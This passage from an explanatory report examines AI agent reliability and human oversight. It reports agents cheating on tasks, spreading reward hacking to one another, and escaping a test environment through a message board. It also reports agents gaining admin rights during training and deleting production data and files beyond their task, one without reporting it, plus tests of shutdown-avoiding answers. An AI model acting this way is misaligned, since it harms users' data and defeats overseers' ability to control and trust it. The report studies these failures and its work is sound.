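Either measure needs a test of success that checks what the agent did rather than how it worded its final message. When Yagubyan had agents repeat office tasks, fewer than 5% of their final messages matched word for word, even where the agents had called the same tools in the same order. A test that compared the wording would have counted nearly every repetition as a failure.

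### When failures are not independent

All three calculations assume that failures are independent, but real failures often come in clusters. The results from Kelly and colleagues show how large the error can be.

The researchers put each version of each question to each model six times. They used the results to estimate pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a question are all correct. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k correct attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has a single-attempt score of 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and 5 of them exclude the wrong answer, so the model's pass^4 is 33%. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four versions of a question, 16 in all. The five best models each got 96% to 98%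 of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure.

The table gives results for four of the models. The last column gives the third sum's prediction, which is the single-try score raised to the power 16.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one version, all correct | All 16 tries correct | Prediction if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
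| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Each model scored lower on 16 tries than on one, but much higher than it would have if the tries were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra tended to get a given version right every time or wrong every time, so asking four times lowered its score by only 0.3 points. Its results across different wordings were closer to independent. If they were fully independent, its 97.5% score would fall to about 90% across the four versions, and the actual figure was 92.4%. For the 12 best models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing another.

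This matters when applying the rule of three, because running one prompt 3,000 times shows how the agent handles that prompt but is little help in predicting how it will handle the prompts its users write. A smaller number of varied tasks may be more informative. The questions aren't typical of an agent's work. The researchers kept only those that at least one model had already failed, the models had no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

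Clustering can also make an accident larger. Consider 1,000 agents, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure today. On average one will fail, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent fails and almost no chance that more than ten do. But if all 1,000 run the same model and would all fail after reading the same faulty web page, there may be a 99.9% chance that none fails and a 0.1% chance that they all fail together, which would be much harder to recover from.

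Task difficulty is one reason failures cluster. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment after exchanging information on an improvised message board. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The rate of misbehaviour therefore depended heavily on how many apparently impossible tasks the test contained, and a developer who measured it only on solvable tasks would have got a misleadingly low figure.

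Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other, including reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing agents individually would not have predicted how often they cheated in a group.

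### Forecasting what tests are too small to show

The rule of three treats each test as a plain pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more from each test by estimating how likely the model was to give a harmful reply to a prompt, even if the reply it actually gave was harmless. They either calculate this from the model's token probabilities or sample many replies to the same prompt and count. If the probabilities for n prompts are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

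1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The first calculation applies here too, but with a different chance of failure for each prompt. Much of the risk usually comes from a few bad prompts, and a model used by millions of people will receive worse ones than any in a test of a thousand. The researchers found that the probability of failure on the worst prompt tends to rise predictably with the number of prompts, so a small test can be used to estimate it for a larger number.

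Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Using ten times as many prompts has cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, another tenfold increase cuts it to about 2.7, and one more to about 1.8. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

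The researchers tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but a developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly need to know whether the chance is nearer to one in a million or one in a hundred. Across all the test sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they encourage people to release a model that isn't ready.

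A second experiment tested behaviour closer to the concerns about agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used a small test to forecast the highest probability that the model would choose such an answer. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

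Measuring which answer an agent chooses on a questionnaire takes much less computation than measuring whether it acts on that answer. In one experiment, researchers sampled 100 replies to each prompt. Doing the same for 900 agent tasks would require 90,000 complete runs, each with perhaps hundreds of tool calls. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as those in real use, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and customers find new uses for a product. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test prompts from past usage or a small public trial, which helps as long as future prompts resemble the earlier ones.

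### How often agents cheat

Some misbehaviour is common enough to count directly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site East Money, reports that the rate in the same test was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

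Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

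The choice of model makes a large difference, but even the best agent cheated in 0.8% of runs. At that rate, an organisation that ran it 100 times would have a 55% chance of at least one cheat if the runs were independent. They probably aren't, and the average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Most customers of such a model would see no cheating, but those whose work resembled that scenario would see it in one run in five.

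Any such rate also depends on how much of the misbehaviour is detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to read agents' trajectories and mark any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs and 3.4% of the successful runs. Kouremetis checked 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of the successes under basic instructions. The audits covered different models and set-ups, so the gap isn't all due to better detection, but anyone relying on the earlier figures would have expected very little cheating.

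### Steering by instruction and training

If a model cheats too often, a developer can instruct or train it not to. Both methods can make cheating much rarer, but they shift token probabilities without setting any to zero, so neither can rule out an action the way removing a tool can.

Kouremetis tested whether instructions reduce cheating, using 22 models and 23 Cybench exercises. Each exercise involves finding a hidden piece of text, and agents cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the system that ran the test. One set of instructions told them to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. A stricter set listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs under the basic instructions to 8.5% under the strictest. The remaining cheating involved less web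 searching and more probing of the test's own infrastructure, perhaps because a list of prohibitions works best against the behaviours it names.

Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and cheating increased in four models. The overall fall in cheating, across about 500 runs for each set of instructions, is far too large to be chance. The results for single models are less certain because each model attempted each exercise only once under each set, so a rise in one model could easily be chance. Likewise, a model that never cheated in 23 runs could still have a true cheating rate of up to 12%.

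OpenAI reports a larger effect. After the July incident, it used the same cybersecurity test to build an evaluation of how readily agents compromise computer systems outside their task. The rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and harness (the surrounding software) from OpenAI's commercial products, compared with the brief, generic instructions it uses when testing research models. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another. The prompt and the harness changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

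A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If agents had compromised a system in half of all runs, a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to 0.5%. The chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 independent runs would still be above 99%.

Training changes the model itself, so its effects don't depend on anyone including an instruction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training software adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. This helps the developer only if the grading rewards the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could try inputs on the hidden library and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received the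 reward, so training made such copying more likely. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrative rights, used them to take over the computer and change the time, and was rewarded.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible for the incident. It says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has observed and is trying to reduce the rest. This is difficult partly because developers sometimes want an unexpected shortcut, so the grading has to distinguish ingenuity from cheating across more tasks than anyone could check by hand.

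How much reasoning a developer allows also affects an agent's behaviour, though not always in the same direction. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, the share of questions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered correctly across all 16 versions and repetitions rose from 35.3% at low reasoning effort to 67.6% at the highest. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, agents that could reason for longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Extra effort may help when a task has a legitimate solution but do harm when it has none, because an agent that keeps trying after legitimate approaches fail may turn to illegitimate ones.

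Writing clear requests also helps and takes less effort. In Yagubyan's experiment, clear requests did more than the choice of model to keep the details of tool calls consistent. An instruction such as "move duplicates to a folder called Review, and delete nothing" helps protect the thesis but doesn't guarantee its safety.

An agent's behaviour depends on everything it reads, including its instructions. Most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The influence carried over to a new problem with no record of anyone else's attempts, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

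### What a prompt can reach

Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, describes what steering can achieve precisely, using a system's reachable set: the states that some permitted input can bring about from a given starting point. For a language model, the starting point is the text so far, and the input is an added prompt of limited length, say ten tokens. An output is reachable if at least one such prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. If adding "Free up as much disk space as possible" makes "deleted" the most likely word after "The second copy should be", then "deleted" is reachable, however unlikely it was before.

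The definition requires only that a suitable prompt exists. Finding that prompt can take a long search, and it may be gibberish to a person. The definition is also easiest to apply to a few tokens chosen by greedy decoding. An agent's final result depends on random choices and on tool results that nobody controls, so a prompt that produces the right next word may do little to determine the agent's hundredth tool call.

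A large reachable set is useful to a developer who wants to steer a model, but it's a problem if other people can add text too. An agent reads emails, web pages and files, and any of these can act as the added prompt. For safety, the developer needs to know that no text the agent might encounter can lead to a harmful action. One prompt that leads to a deletion proves that deletion is reachable. A long search that finds no such prompt is weaker evidence that deletion is unreachable, because it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

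## How much faster do agents act than people can respond?

Where nobody can rule out a harmful action in advance, someone has to stop the agent after it has started, and may be too slow. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned of this in *Science* in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His evidence was modest. He cited checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. But his argument requires only that the machine be faster than people. Such a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it was doing, so criticism comes too late to matter, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can see it and brake.

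Wiener saw that people can lose control of a machine even when its off switch works. When a machine handles information faster than its operators can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because they can't sense what position their bodies are in. Passi and Singh make a modern version of this point in their complaint about pause buttons.

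A machine can act faster than people can respond and still be under control. An airbag inflates before the driver can react, but it does only one thing, and engineers decided beforehand when it should. Wiener wanted people's understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. That is hard with an agent that chooses its own steps, so it helps to work out how much the agent can do before anyone reacts.

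### The parts of response time

Suppose an agent has started emailing customers the wrong invoices. Five things have to happen before the emails stop, and the response time is the total time they take.

1. Somebody notices. A customer complains, say, five minutes after the first wrong invoice.
2. An employee works out that the agent is the cause and that more invoices are going out. This takes two minutes.
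3. The employee decides whether to stop the agent, which would also hold up the correct invoices. This takes another minute.
4. The employee delivers the stop, which means finding the right screen and logging in. That is one more minute, if the agent obeys. An OpenClaw agent once went on deleting email from its owner's inbox after the owner had told it to stop.
5. The stop takes effect, in this case almost at once.

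The damage is then roughly

harmful actions completed = action rate × response time + actions already under way

The last term is the number of actions the agent issued before it stopped that will still go through. Suppose the agent sends 20 wrong invoices a minute, the response takes nine minutes, and another 30 invoices are waiting in the mail server's queue when the agent stops. Customers will receive 20 × 9 + 30 = 210 wrong invoices. An alert that cut the time to notice the problem from five minutes to one would prevent 80 of these, compared with at most 20 for an instant stop button.

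The formula assumes a steady rate and treats every action as equally harmful. Its result must also be capped, since an agent can't delete more files than exist. If several agents make the same mistake at the same time, their rates add up.

### The pace of an agent

Gond and colleagues measured a server that generated about 85 tokens, or around 64 English words, a second for each of ten requests. A practised reader reads about four words a second, so the text for each request appeared about 16 times as fast as such a reader could read it. Speeds differ between models and services, but a person trying to read everything an agent writes will usually fall behind.

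Tool calls come more slowly, because the agent has to write each one and wait for the result. If an agent at that speed writes 150 tokens for each call, including its reasoning, and the tool takes a second to respond, it will make about 22 calls a minute. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens before each call, it will make two or three a minute. These figures are illustrative, and a call that runs a long test or loads a slow website can take minutes.

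Several agents can also work at once, and Vaid's experiments included networks of 256. If each agent made 20 calls a minute, together they would make 5,120. A supervisor who spent one second on each call would need about 85 minutes to check one minute's work.

The number of tool calls is also a poor measure of harm. One call can start a script, a small program that carries out thousands of operations without further input from the model. The script runs at the computer's speed, so even a model that reasons slowly and carefully can do damage very quickly.

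### The pace of a person

Studies of automated driving have carefully measured how long people take to intervene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In each, a car drove itself, nearly always in a simulator, until an alarm or a hazard on the road required the person to take over. The experiments measured the time from that moment until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 average times, covering different groups and conditions, was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

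Response times depended heavily on circumstances. People holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average, while those who had already taken over once in the experiment were a second faster the next time. In the few studies that compared types of alarm, people responded 1.41 seconds faster to alarms with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Someone supervising an agent tends to be in the slower group in all three comparisons, because they are busy with other work, out of practice at emergencies and relying on a line of text in a window.

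The driver also has the advantages of a hazard in plain view, a wheel and pedals within easy reach, and years of practice that have made the right movements almost automatic. If there is an alarm, the driver doesn't have to notice the hazard unaided. The measured time ends when the driver acts, so it excludes the time the car takes to slow down. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds, before any braking begins.

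Even in this favourable case, individuals could be much slower than the mean times, and collisions come from the outliers, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the results. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Liang (2025) notes that drivers with more time available generally take over later but perform better. According to an earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

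Supervising an agent involves more reading than driving does. At four words a second, a supervisor needs 50 seconds to read a 200-word account of what the agent is doing. The 90 messages that Magentic-One's agents exchanged about presidents' birthplaces would take half an hour to read at that speed. Three seconds is therefore close to the best response time to expect from someone who is ready to intervene. A minute is more plausible for someone who is paying attention but has to find out what is happening.

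### Harm in a single step

Some actions do all their damage at once, so no person can react fast enough to stop it. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and vehicle records for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a third-party coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

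According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. To do so it used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single request, which required no confirmation, and in nine seconds the volume and the backups stored in it were deleted.

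In the formula, the harm counts as one action regardless of the response time. Even if Crane had been watching and had halted the agent a second after it sent the request, Railway's servers would still have carried the request out. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but it made no difference to the deletion.

Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token gave too much access, but they disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that were available, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but allowed no such period when a program sent the same instruction directly.

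They also differ on the loss. When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had still not said whether it could recover the data, and Crane had restored a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab later reported that the other backups had only looked unavailable and that Railway had recovered everything. By then, the rental firms had spent a Saturday without records of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent that day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

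When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation from the log afterward, as any reader could. According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own rules did tell the agent not to do this kind of thing.

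Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, so that an agent can't destroy data "in a single round-trip". With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough.

Similar accidents keep happening on personal computers. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a command that wiped most of a user's Mac. It listed three folders to delete and then, by mistake, "~/", which means the user's entire home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another case. Each such command is a single decision, but the computer takes some time to delete the files, so a person who stops it quickly might save a few.

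### Harm in a burst

When harmful actions come in a burst, each second people take to respond allows more damage. Automated trading programs have lost large sums of money this way. A striking recent example with an agent comes from a developer's Reddit post in September 2026, which the press picked up and which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* repeats the post's central claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. No one else seems to have confirmed the numbers, but the mechanism is familiar.

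InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), from a Ukrainian technology site, describes the incident in more detail. The developer asked the agent to repair software for analysing past prices of stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere on the computer. When the agent cleared out the old test environment, it treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them to the developer's real files. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

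That is about 468 working files a second. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French programming site Developpez.com, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written. The agent made one mistake, and the script repeated it tens of thousands of times. A person could have written the same faulty script, though a cautious person might have tested it on a single folder first.

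The table shows the formula's results for this case and for the earlier estimates for agents, excluding anything already under way. The results are a worst case, especially for the 256 agents, because every action is counted as harmful.

| Source of the harm | Stopped after 2.72 seconds | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent making 20 tool calls a minute | 1 action | 20 | 200 |
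| 256 agents making 20 calls a minute each | 230 actions | 5,120 | 51,200 |
| The deletion script, at 468 working files a second | 1,270 files | 28,100 | all 48,218 |

A person who reacted as quickly as a driver would have saved 97% of the files, while someone who took a minute would have lost more than half. Someone watching would have had little reason to react at first, because the agent was supposed to delete some files. The script deleted about 540 files a second overall, so a person who knew exactly how many files should be deleted, but saw only a count of deletions, would have noticed nothing wrong for the first 13 seconds.

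Losing fewer files might not have reduced the harm in proportion, because the script also damaged the project's Git repository, which lets programmers restore earlier versions of their work. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. If the script reached those stored copies early, the developer would have been unable to restore the files already deleted, even if the script had been stopped quickly.

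The developer first learned of the problem from the agent, whose message, translated back from Ukrainian, read roughly "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The report was honest and prompt, but the deletion had already finished. The ten successful jobs had offered little warning either, since an agent that ruins one job in four would still get through ten in a row about 6% of the time.

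### Harm that builds up slowly

Wiener's example of slow harm is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production. The owner goes bankrupt with a large stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory doesn't have to be fast for this to happen, because people who could stop it at any time may not know they have a reason to.

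Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds a week and wrongly approves five of them. If nobody notices for six months, it will have approved 130 bad refunds. Stopping it in ten seconds rather than an hour would then make no practical difference, because nearly all the delay came before anyone noticed the problem. Weekly audits would help far more. A reviewer who checks ten random refunds each week has about a 42% chance of seeing at least one bad refund in the first week and an 88% chance within four weeks, by which time the agent will have approved 20 bad refunds instead of 130.

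The calculation assumes that the reviewer will recognise a bad refund. That assumption can be wrong, as it was with the fruit-fly agent that Passi and Singh describe. A reviewer who sampled a hundred such results without checking the steps behind them would have approved them all.

Some cases fall in between. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe, a user on Google's developer forum, quotes an agent's explanation that a command to delete one folder had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed an entire web application. If that is right, someone watching the screen could have noticed that a small job was taking far too long and stopped it. But the explanation is the agent's own, and it doesn't establish when the files were deleted, so they could all have been lost in the first few seconds.

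### Is most agent work slow enough to watch?

These accidents are probably rare, and an agent usually spends its time reading, reasoning and waiting for tests to finish. At two or three tool calls a minute, an attentive person can follow the agent's work and step in between calls. Watching might even have helped PocketOS, because the agent had to find a token before it could delete anything. A person who saw it open an unrelated file and take a token from it would have had reason to stop it.

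An agent's average pace is a poor guide to its pace at the moment of harm. The developer who lost the files had seen ten jobs go well before a single command did the damage in under two minutes. To catch that command, somebody would have had to read the script before it ran and notice that it mishandled junctions. A slow agent gives people time to do this, but the time helps only if they know which of its many commands to check.

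People are also less likely to watch an agent throughout a longer job. The research organisation METR measures job length by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, in which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's largely software tasks it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

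Those hours measure the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. If an agent did a 27-hour job in three hours, a watcher would have to take in nine hours' worth of skilled work every hour. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that margin applies here, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend towards longer jobs is more certain than any single figure.

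Watching agents also gets harder when one person runs several, even if each is slow. Ten agents that each make two tool calls a minute produce a call every three seconds. An alerted driver takes about that long to grab the wheel, so the person has no time to read the command.

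## Why do people step in late even when they are supervising?

A person who has time to watch an agent and the authority to stop it may still act too late. Supervising a machine that usually works makes people less attentive and, over time, less able to do the work themselves. In an organisation, whoever sees the first sign of trouble must also recognise what it means and tell someone who can decide to stop the agent. In 2026, staff at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission nearly eight weeks before the company began shutting down the tests that had led to a break-in at another company.

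### What watching does to the watcher

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the ironies of automation, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, but then leave a person to check the machine's work and take over when it does the job badly. That person gets little practice at the job and has to take over when it is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise agents.

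Supervisors' attention is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. More reliable agents make this problem worse because their mistakes are rarer. If an agent makes 20 tool calls a minute and one in 100 is a mistake, its supervisor sees a mistake every five minutes and has a reason to stay alert. If only one in 5,000 is a mistake, the supervisor waits about four hours for it and will probably be thinking about something else by then. Passi and Singh accordingly warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. The reliable agent is still the better choice. The other agent makes 50 mistakes in 5,000 calls, and its supervisor would have to catch 49 of them to match the reliable agent with no supervision at all.

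People also tend to trust a machine's suggestions over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that flagged events needing a response but occasionally missed one. These students responded to 59% of the events the aid missed, while students with no aid responded to 97% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

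This bias can easily do harm at an approval gate, because the person sees the agent's proposal before forming a view. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before making up their own minds. A user who reads "Delete the duplicate file 'thesis final (1)'?" starts from the idea that the file is a duplicate.

Professionals take shortcuts too. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or cheats on the tests.

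Someone who has stopped following the work also needs time to catch up before stepping in. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for a person's understanding of what is happening and what it means. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with the help of an expert system, an early kind of AI program that followed hand-written rules. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation had less situation awareness and took longer to make decisions themselves. People who had shared the decisions with the system were less affected. Bainbridge noted that operators at some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A user whose agent asks for permission at its 140th tool call has had no such preparation, and may have been doing other work during the previous 139.

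Skills decline more slowly than attention, and the evidence that agents cause this decline is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings of reduced critical thinking and vigilance among heavy AI users, but much of that research concerns chatbots, essay writing or older forms of automation, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging. A supervisor who loses attention over an afternoon can recover it with a break, but a programmer who hasn't debugged anything unaided for a year needs practice.

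### Approval fatigue

An approval gate stops the agent until somebody answers, but it doesn't ensure that they think first. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. The person answering is usually also the person who wants the work done. Each prompt interrupts the other work that the agent was supposed to free them to do, and saying yes is the quickest way to get back to it.

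Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. A careful person would also approve nearly everything from an agent whose requests are nearly always reasonable, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. To measure fatigue, a researcher would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approved.

Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to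 watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is sensible for code that has a backup, but it would not have saved the thesis. The figures also compare different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may be the ones whose work suits an unsupervised agent.

People give up on checking an agent's requests because checking takes time and harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, a proper check takes 30 seconds, and one request in 4,000 is harmful. The user would spend 100 minutes a day checking, and would need about 33 hours over 20 days to catch a single harmful request. Few people will do that for long, and telling them to be more careful won't make the checks any faster. If only five of the 200 requests are hard to undo, and the harness lets the others through without asking, checking takes two and a half minutes a day.

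Careless approval could also affect later models, because developers can train their systems on people's responses. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight becomes part of the training. If users approve a reckless command without reading it, and a developer counts their approval as a sign of good behaviour, the next model may issue more such commands. This risk is plausible, but the effect has not yet been measured.

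### How to make approval gates work

Fatigue comes from asking people too often about things that don't matter, so an approval gate can still work if it appears rarely, states the consequences, and comes before an irreversible action. When an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the hosting company carried out the request without asking anyone to confirm it. A prompt reading "Run this command?" above a line of code might not have helped much. People would find it much harder to approve "Permanently delete the live customer database and its backups?" out of habit, especially if they hadn't seen another prompt all day.

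Dayos sorts its IT requests by risk in advance to keep prompts rare. For long jobs, where nobody can foresee every step, OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole trajectory and looks for signs that it is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and ask the user to look. The user gets fewer prompts and has more reason to read each one, but isn't alerted to problems the monitor misses.

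Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points and build displays that help people catch up when they lose track of an agent's work. They want employers to teach supervisors the signs of fatigue, rotate them before their attention fails, and keep them practiced in the work they supervise. These ideas come mostly from research on other kinds of automation, where they have a long history. They also cost money. A company that rotates supervisors and has them do some of the work by hand gives up part of the savings it bought the agent to achieve.

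That may be why oversight so often falls to the user. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI, which told users "you're always in control" when it announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025. In their view, a user who can't see or control what the agent is doing becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. They recommend that employers assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

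The computational biology team that Passi and Singh observed checked its agents' work afterwards instead of watching them continuously. It designed repeatable laboratory tasks, ran the agents under fixed conditions and then searched the outputs and logs for hidden shortcuts. This works for benchmark tasks because a failed run does no harm and the team can repeat it, but an agent that is already sending payments to suppliers needs supervision while it works.

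Even a well-placed gate covers only actions that somebody has identified as dangerous. Some harm comes from a long series of steps, none of which looks serious enough to stop. Large organisations therefore employ security staff to investigate suspicious patterns and respond at any hour. OpenAI had such staff in the summer of 2026. Because these staff aren't using the agent for their own work, they should be less likely to let its actions through without checking them.

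### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

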